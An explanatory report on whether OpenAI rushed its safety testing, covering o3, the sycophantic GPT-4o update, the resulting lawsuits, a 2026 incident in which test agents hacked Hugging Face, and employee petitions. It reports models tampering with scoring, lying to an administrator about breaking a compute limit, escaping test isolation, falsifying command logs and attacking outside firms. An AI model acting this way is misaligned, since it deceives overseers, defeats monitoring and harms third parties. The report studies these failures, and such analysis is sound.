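One person who was testing o3 called the change "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports this person's view that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, and that growing demand made the company want to release models faster even as they became more capable and more dangerous. This is an unusually direct claim that commercial pressure shortened a test. The person hoped that the release would not turn out to be a catastrophic mistake, but did not say that o3 had failed a test or describe a specific danger in it.

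The critics compared o3 with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing raises safety concerns* (2025). With one week, they would presumably have missed those capabilities.

o3 did not necessarily need six months as well. OpenAI had already released other reasoning models, including o1 and o3-mini, so testers had some idea what to look for. They could also reuse tests that did not exist when GPT-4 was new. But existing tests are best at finding known problems. If a model has an ability that earlier models lacked, testers may find it only by chance while experimenting, and that kind of work is the first to be cut when testing time is short.

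Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the faster schedule. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company had made its testing more efficient by automating it. Heidecke said that OpenAI had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". This is a reasonable answer to a complaint about how little time testing was given, because software can put thousands of questions to a model and grade the answers much faster than people can. A test that takes two days may therefore be as thorough as one that used to take a month.

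Automation does not resolve a more specific complaint about a missing test. Someone who wants to misuse a model may train it further on specialised data, for instance about viruses, to bring out abilities that the ordinary version does not show. OpenAI had committed to doing this kind of "fine-tuning" itself to see how dangerous its models could become, but the Financial Times reported that it had done so only with older, less capable models. The Decoder found that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o on one biological task but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard required such tests, that it followed best practice and that it documented its methods openly. Even if all of that is true, it remains unknown what a fine-tuned o3 could have done.

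A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI was testing "checkpoints", versions of a model saved during development. If developers keep improving the model after the tests, the public gets a version that nobody has tested. OpenAI said that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. In the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) said that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. METR had evaluated earlier checkpoints.

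METR had longer to test o3 than the "days" in the headlines. OpenAI's system card gives 15 days, while The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* gives three weeks. The Financial Times may still have been right about other testers. In February, METR had received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only a week before that model's release.

In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple "agent scaffolds", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. It expected more effort to bring out better performance from the model. METR added that testing a model's capabilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risk.

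Even in that time, METR found that o3 beat METR's forecast of how capable models would be by then. It also found that the model tried to cheat in roughly 1% of attempts, by getting a high score without doing the task. One task was to make code run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 attempts at this task, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by changing the timer so that the code only appeared to run fast.

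Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had similar results. It gave o3 and o4-mini a job that needed more than the 100 computing credits available and told them not to change the limit. In one example, the model raised the limit to 500 and, when an administrator asked, falsely replied that it had stayed within the original amount.

METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, and Apollo thought it unlikely that either model would cause a catastrophe by scheming. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that both models were below the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI released the models on 16 April and reported the cheating and the deception in the system card.

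The card also reports that o3 made up answers 33% of the time on a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI wrote that o3 tends to make more claims overall, both correct and false, and that it needed more research to understand why. A result like this would not normally have stopped a launch at that time.

When the news site Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. Obsolete's article, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, also quotes a former employee who wrote that safety procedures at OpenAI had been "very siloed", and that they could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. If most employees were equally unsure, some of the critics may not have known about tests that OpenAI had run, and few employees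 could have noticed a broken promise.

METR's access improved within months. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR called its evaluation of OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, "a big step forward". OpenAI answered a checklist of questions that helped METR judge whether its test results were misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not hiding its abilities.

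### The flattering update, April 2025

Just over a week after releasing o3, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024, and it did not announce this one because it expected the changes to be subtle. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and, OpenAI wrote, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

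The trouble began in training, when OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that users give to ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A user wants to quit their job tonight without a plan, and the model could question the idea or cheer them on. The main reward signal gives the cautious answer 0.8 and the cheerful one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the cautious answer scores higher, at 0.76 against 0.54. If they make up half, the cheerful answer scores higher, at 0.70 against 0.60, and training makes the model more likely to cheer people on.

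The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

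The tests before release mostly looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of questions, including those about behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

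Some of the expert testers who talked with the model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about a change in its tone and style. None of the testers specifically identified the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI does not report that anyone asked it to cancel the launch. The company gave more weight to its good quantitative results than to the testers' vague impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

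OpenAI's mistake is easier to see in hindsight. Experienced testers probably feel uneasy about some models that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI has not said how often that happens. If the testers raised similar doubts about most updates, ignoring their doubts this time was understandable, but if they rarely did, the company should have taken them much more seriously.

It is also unclear how much commercial pressure influenced the launch. In its account, OpenAI mentions no deadline or rival and says it launched the model because users responded positively. A company that sells a chatbot has a commercial interest in people liking it, so commercial pressure may have influenced what OpenAI chose to measure. But a company with no need for money would also want to know whether users found its model helpful. This case is better evidence that OpenAI gave too much weight to popularity than that it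 was in a hurry.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation) to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

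OpenAI promised afterwards to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to what hands-on testers noticed. A tester's judgement alone could stop a launch, even when the user trials looked good. In some cases, volunteers would try a new version first and comment on it. The company also said it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations. The testers' unease would have counted for much more under these rules, although an executive would still have to decide whether it was enough to stop a launch.

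### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The flattering update lasted only a few days, but families and former users have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o more broadly. One of the first cases came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that they sued on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. The same day, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve and wrote that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn’t make a hard moment worse".

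Other families also sued. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases be coordinated so that one court could deal with their shared questions, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises. Some accuse OpenAI of knowingly releasing a sycophantic and manipulative version of its chatbot, according to Crowell's *California Cases to Watch in 2026*.

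State governments have made the most explicit allegations about rushed testing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, filed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI falsely claimed its products were safe while moving from one release to the next without enough safety testing. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy to keep people engaged and make them dependent. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. These suits cover OpenAI's products in general, not only GPT-4o.

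The eight lawsuits are not independent pieces of evidence, because the states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints are identical. The complaints also rely partly on warnings from whistleblowers and other insiders. The suits show that public officials take those warnings seriously, but they don't prove that the warnings are true.

The length of testing matters more for some legal claims than for others. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, so a compressed testing schedule or an ignored warning could be important. Under strict liability, a plaintiff can win by showing that the product was defective and caused the harm, even if the company was careful. A family could therefore win its case without any court deciding that OpenAI had rushed.

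The families must also show that ChatGPT contributed to what happened. In one case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025 after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update more than three months earlier, so the update alone can't explain the killing. If the allegation is right, the product still had a problem after the update was withdrawn.

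By 1 December 2026, the San Francisco court had 33 coordinated cases before it, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that OpenAI had also failed to stop a separate suit by Soelberg's estate, but that only allows the case to continue. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared on 1 December, it was still undecided whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible for the deaths. The coordinated cases may eventually produce better evidence than the newspapers had, because plaintiffs can use discovery to demand a company's internal documents.

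### Builders, testers and reviewers

Most of the people known to have objected were testers or reviewers. At Google, reviewers who worked on AI governance formally advised against releasing Bard. The employees who complained in internal messages had tried Bard, but Bloomberg does not say whether any had helped to build it. The complaints about GPT-4o's launch centred on OpenAI's safety team, though the Post does not give the jobs of its three anonymous sources. With o3, the critics included people who were testing the model or had tested earlier ones. The former employee who objected to testing checkpoints had a technical job and could have been a builder.

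The flattering update is the clearest case of unease among people close to building a model. OpenAI describes the experts who tested it hands-on as experienced model designers, so they understood how the company's models were supposed to behave. They were also the only objectors whose company later said publicly that it should have listened to them. For the other releases, there is little record of what the builders thought. They may have been less worried than the safety staff, or less willing to talk to reporters.

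## What did OpenAI employees warn of before the incidents of 2026?

When OpenAI hurried its tests of GPT-4o and o3, critics feared that testers would miss a fault and users would discover it after release. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, however, OpenAI's models did harm while the company was still testing them. The tests used agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task on their own with software tools. Some of these agents also attacked other organisations.

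Months before the attack, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so that OpenAI could release the models on time. This is a more direct link between a release deadline and actual harm than critics of Bard, GPT-4o or o3 described, but the order of events does not prove that the deadline caused the attack.

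### The emails and the executives' reply

The New York Times revealed the exchange on 29 September 2026, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints its account. The Times's reporters viewed messages in which the two employees said they were worried about poor monitoring during tests meant to find out how capable the models were and to make them secure. The Times dates the emails only to "months before" the models "went rogue".

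The Times writes that executives replied that the tests "needed to move forward as quickly as possible" for the models to come out on time. It is less clear how much of this reply the reporters saw. The Times refers to "exchanges" between employees and executives, so the reporters may have read both sides, but it explicitly attributes only the employees' worries to messages it viewed. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures is based on the account of the two employees, who spoke anonymously because the company had not authorised them to talk.

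The Times does not give the employees' jobs, so they could have built models, worked on safety or done neither. They complained that safeguards around the tests were weak, not that a particular model was too dangerous to release. It is also unclear exactly what they wanted OpenAI to do, since "monitoring" could mean software that reads everything an agent does or a person with the authority to stop a test.

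The emails may have been part of a longer dispute. In 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the Times report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, two employees say that OpenAI ignored, or acted very slowly on, months of internal complaints about testing and about flaws in its everyday security software. If these two employees also wrote the emails, their account does not independently confirm the story.

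Korbak, Wang and Balesni, by contrast, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until recently they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers in October for a "breach of trust", according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a company can let its employees object freely and still not do what they ask.

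OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company had always been committed to AI safety and took every security report and concern seriously. He said it had dedicated internal channels for reporting safety problems and acted immediately when independent researchers reported a vulnerability. He also said the company had kept updating its safety work as its models became more capable, but recognised that it needed to improve faster. It had slowed some AI development, he said, and was changing its plans to strengthen protections during research and testing. In 杨's account, Pusateri neither disputed the emails nor explained the executives' reply about releasing on time.

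### From the first signs to the attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives most of the dates below. Information about the 27 June alert comes from a longer technical report that OpenAI published the same day. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes that report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
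|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees warn executives about poor monitoring during tests |
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents' activity, but on-call staff let the test continue |
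| 5 July | After an outage that agents caused, OpenAI opens a security investigation and repairs the affected system |
| 8 July | Cybersecurity tests resume, and agents start exchanging messages again |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has hacked it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

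At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They did much of this within 13 hours. They also broke further into OpenAI's systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. According to Constantin, the secrets included the credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert in June.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

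Many of the agents were working on hacking tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They looked for ways to trick the software that scored them, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that software worked. Agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task, and many joined anyway, though some refused. The effort was also unnecessary, because the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers and were trying to get past an extra check that OpenAI's scorer did not make.

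Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that, apart from what they noted in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or how it planned to prevent another. Their findings show that OpenAI failed to keep the agents apart, but most of the evidence about how its staff responded comes from the company itself.

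The team that saw agents using the message board in late May did not tell everyone who needed to know, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They repaired the damaged system, unintentionally erasing the board, and allowed the tests to restart. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face announced the hack. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and changed "could" to "should" in its shorter public summary.

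### Harm before any release

Safety staff usually object to a deadline because it leaves too little time to find out whether a model is dangerous. At OpenAI in July, the testing itself was dangerous. To measure how well its models could hack, the company gave them difficult hacking tasks and ran them with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. A model in such a test is freer to do damage than it will be after release, so the people running the test need to watch it more closely.

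Delaying the release would have helped only if OpenAI had used the extra time to improve the test environment and the monitoring before testing further. Running the same tests for another month without better monitoring would have given the agents another month in which to attack somebody.

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, and no warning label or system card could have protected it, because OpenAI publishes those when it releases a model. This fits the economic argument that a company that rushes bears only part of the harm from an accident. OpenAI bore some of the harm through delayed research and extra security work, but it had put another company at risk to learn about its own models.

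### Would better monitoring have prevented it?

OpenAI's findings suggest that the two employees had identified a real weakness. The company already had software that read models' written reasoning and flagged dangerous behaviour. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its employees' coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that the system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

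The need to test models with fewer safeguards does not explain this gap. Researchers have to remove a filter that blocks hacking to measure how well a model can hack, but they can keep software that only monitors for an escape without affecting the result.

Still, OpenAI made its estimate after studying what the agents had done, and an earlier version of the monitoring system might have missed some of it. The estimate also covers only the attack on Hugging Face. On 9 July, two days before that attack, an agent took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI does not say whether an alert would have come early enough to prevent this.

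Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had also begun to falsify their own records in small ways. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had run a different command from the one shown. A monitor would have had a better chance of catching this if it read the agents' reasoning as well as their commands, since the agents wrote openly about what they were planning.

The bigger difficulty is getting somebody to act on an alert. OpenAI received a warning from an internal team in May and another from a monitoring tool in June, but it didn't stop the tests for good after either one. If the employees were asking only for more monitoring, OpenAI might have received a third warning and carried on. Since the attack, OpenAI has told staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With both the monitoring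 and that rule, OpenAI would probably have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

It is harder to show that the release deadline was why OpenAI lacked these protections. If the Times describes the executives' reply correctly, it shows what they prioritized when the employees complained. But OpenAI has not explained why it left these tests unmonitored, or why the on-call staff let the June test continue. The staff may have been worried about the schedule or may have misjudged what they were seeing.

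The research model mainly responsible for the attack also had no release date, which makes it less likely that a deadline contributed but doesn't rule it out. The same tests included GPT-5.6 Sol, which copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset, and OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. A company could rush a test to keep one model's launch on schedule and be harmed by another model in the same test. Nobody has shown that this happened in July.

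There is better evidence that monitoring and stronger isolation take time. When OpenAI added them after the attack, it reported "substantial engineering effort, at significant cost and delays to frontier research". An executive trying to meet a launch date would have had a reason to put that work off.

### Other explanations

OpenAI's security problems seem to be older than the 2026 deadlines. Employees were raising concerns about its security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The company was then under much less pressure from rivals and customers.

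Outside researchers also had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. In July 2026, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI about a flaw that would let an attacker read all of its employees' Slack conversations. 杨 writes that OpenAI first objected to how Hacktron had tested the flaw, though its chief information security officer later apologised and the company paid a $6,500 reward. In September, the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose ChatGPT users' private conversations if an attacker had already compromised their device. The foundation heard nothing for a long time, until one of its analysts contacted people at OpenAI directly. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

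These accounts are hard to reconcile with Pusateri's statement that OpenAI acts immediately on such reports. Neither outside report seems to have threatened a release date, which suggests that OpenAI's executives might have neglected the employees' warnings even without a launch to prepare for. But commercial pressure may be part of the reason security work was slow. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI's security was roughly what one would expect from a lab that had expanded very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its own systems.

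Flaws in training explain why the agents attacked anyone at all, which deadlines and weak security cannot explain. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating by exploiting the systems around them. Such cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and OpenAI thinks rewarding it may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. The company had also trained agents to work in teams, which it believes led some to look for ways to communicate when they were supposed to be working alone.

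The hacking test made these habits worse. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An agent trained to keep trying had no acceptable way to give up. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

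However, when OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Training may have made the models inclined to cheat, but OpenAI's choices about the test made them much more likely to act on that inclination.

Other companies have had similar accidents. Meta told a model to hack a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real one whose website had the same name. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Meta said that Irregular, a contractor helping with the tests, had wrongly given the model access to the internet. Anthropic blamed the same mistake by Irregular for three cases in which its models hacked outside companies. Irregular said it had fixed the problem and was developing new standards for safe testing. Google has disclosed that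 a model left its test environment and attacked other computers. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

These cases show that a test can go badly wrong even when no executive has refused a request for better monitoring. In the Meta and Anthropic cases, the immediate cause was a contractor's error. The cases are less useful for ruling out commercial pressure, because Google, Meta and Anthropic are also competing to release better models. A fair comparison would need a developer with equally capable agents and no rivals, and none exists.

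OpenAI has reported more incidents than the others, including some in which its models tried to break into US government websites without being told to. This may reflect worse practices or more disclosure. The company published six of the cases in September under a new system for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). 杨's summary does not connect any of the later incidents to a release deadline.

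Later that month, OpenAI announced that its newest models had got past recently added protections and reached the internet again. It paused training of its most capable models and then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had already held up research that summer to strengthen its security, so unwillingness to spend time on protection cannot fully explain why this happened again.

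## How many of the people who build the models think the pace is unsafe?

Two employees warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring before the July attack, but their emails don't show how many of OpenAI's thousands of employees agreed. No one appears to have published a representative poll of the staff at any leading AI company. The nearest thing to a count is "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed by early August 2026. The signatures show that some of the most senior builders worry about the pace of AI development, but not whether most builders do. The signatories did not call any released model unsafe.

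### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Its signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that the world would need "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated AI development, AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. Each generation might then build the next one faster than people could, a process called recursive self-improvement. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI's abilities would soon advance beyond anyone's understanding or control.

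Several signatories lead model development at their companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, its chief research officer; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. Amodei also signed. Notebookcheck also lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence.

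The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 1,273 by 30 July (Le360, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Most signatories had therefore signed before the public saw it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, so the total partly reflects whom the organisers managed to reach.

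The signatories name competition as the obstacle to slowing down, and write that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do it alone. This is the fourth premise of the argument about racing, that rivals will not wait. Some of the signatories who endorse it are among the people who decide how fast the models are developed.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) quotes three objections to the request. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied, "It is their company. They could just stop." The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down, and other critics suspected large companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Sinofsky has a point about Amodei, who can delay a model and did so in November. But an engineer who signed has no such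 power, and can reasonably ask for a rule that binds every company.

### The share of each company's staff

A GitHub user saved a copy of the list on the evening of 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

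Turning these counts into shares requires each company's headcount, and the available figures disagree. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints headcounts that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn that same day. Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart that The Information updated in July, puts OpenAI's headcount at less than half of Trask's figure.

| Company | Signatories on 28 July | Employees | Share who signed |
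|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 (LinkedIn) | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 (LinkedIn) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI | 330 | about 4,500 (The Information) | 7.3% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (LinkedIn) | 1.9% |

LinkedIn's number for OpenAI is probably too high, because anyone can list a company as their employer and people who leave may not update their profiles. The Information's number may be too low. Fortune (2026) reported in March, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI already had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000. If it had reached 8,000 by July, which would have been quick, 4.1% of its employees had signed.

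The Google figure is the least reliable, because Trask's headcount seems to cover mainly Google DeepMind, while the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer in its cloud business. Meta employs tens of thousands of people, so its 62 signatories are well under 1% of its staff.

About one in ten Anthropic employees signed on the first day, as did a smaller share of OpenAI employees. These figures cover all employees, including many who sell the models. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026, Epoch AI) reports a fast increase in openings for sales and similar roles. The share who signed may therefore be higher among the people who build the models. For illustration, if half of Anthropic's employees were technical and accounted for 90% of its signatures, about 17% of the technical staff would have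 signed.

Nobody outside the companies can replace that guess with an actual count, because most of Anthropic's signatories gave their job as "Member of Technical Staff" or left it out. OpenAI's signatories were sometimes more specific. At least six work on pre-training, including the lead for pre-training systems, and others work on reinforcement learning. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, also signed, but so did recruiters, account executives, a labour economist and a lawyer.

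The views of the people who did not sign are even harder to infer. Some presumably disagreed with the statement, while others never saw it, disliked its wording or avoid petitions on principle. We therefore can't tell how many of the 90% of Anthropic's employees who did not sign are comfortable with the pace and how many agree with the 10% who did.

### What the signatories agreed to

The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked for tools to make this possible. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

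Someone who considers today's pace perfectly safe could therefore sign the statement. Mowshowitz admires it for this reason, because people could support it without agreeing that the time to slow down had come or accepting any particular view of how bad the risks are. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the wording was "softpedaling" for the same reason. Both reactions suggest that the organisers gained signatures by asking for less.

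Seventy people added public comments on the first day, some of them lukewarm. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, wrote elsewhere, "I'm not in favor of stopping".

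Others went much further than the statement. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described "a deadly race" that people had to slow down together to survive. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for misaligned models, came closest to objecting to releases. Carroll expected new models every couple of weeks, each making misuse and misalignment significantly more dangerous, and feared that safety work would not keep up. Carroll thought an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might be urgently needed soon.

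The signatories did not speak for their employers, although OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed it, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

### The resignation and public statements of September 2026

On 6 September, Pachocki made a stronger claim than the one he had signed in July. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. His statement is compatible with both decisions, because "for much longer" allows for a little more time at maximum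 speed. Still, the head of research at a leading company was saying that its safety methods were not good enough for where it was heading.

Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his first post, reproduced by the Turkish news site Harici, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends.

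Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The remark about OpenAI is hard to reconcile with the claim that the people who build AI earnestly fear that it will kill them. Perhaps Coxon meant that OpenAI's staff accept the possibility in principle but do not let it affect their work.

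In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes became "excessive paranoia" that helped people justify pushing ahead. His resignation is therefore strong evidence that one builder considered the race unsafe, but no evidence that Anthropic had released a model too early. He had been there for only four months, so he might not have seen an early release if there had been one.

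Three of Anthropic's safety researchers publicly supported Coxon while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent systems and was not clearly on track to get one. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

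Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

If Marks is right, the people who know most are the most worried, which would make their concern harder to dismiss. The July petition fits this claim. About 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, and Mowshowitz notes that the share was far higher among the best-known people. But petition organisers naturally approach famous people first. Marks also published no figures, and an employee of one company is poorly placed to compare seniority and worry across all of them.

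Coxon and Hubinger made slightly different predictions. Coxon described a danger before the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. It is also unclear from Hubinger's "we" how many of his colleagues would give a number as high as 10%. Later in September, he wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Hubinger, a safety researcher, was responding to an essay by Amodei, the chief executive, and the two agreed on this point.

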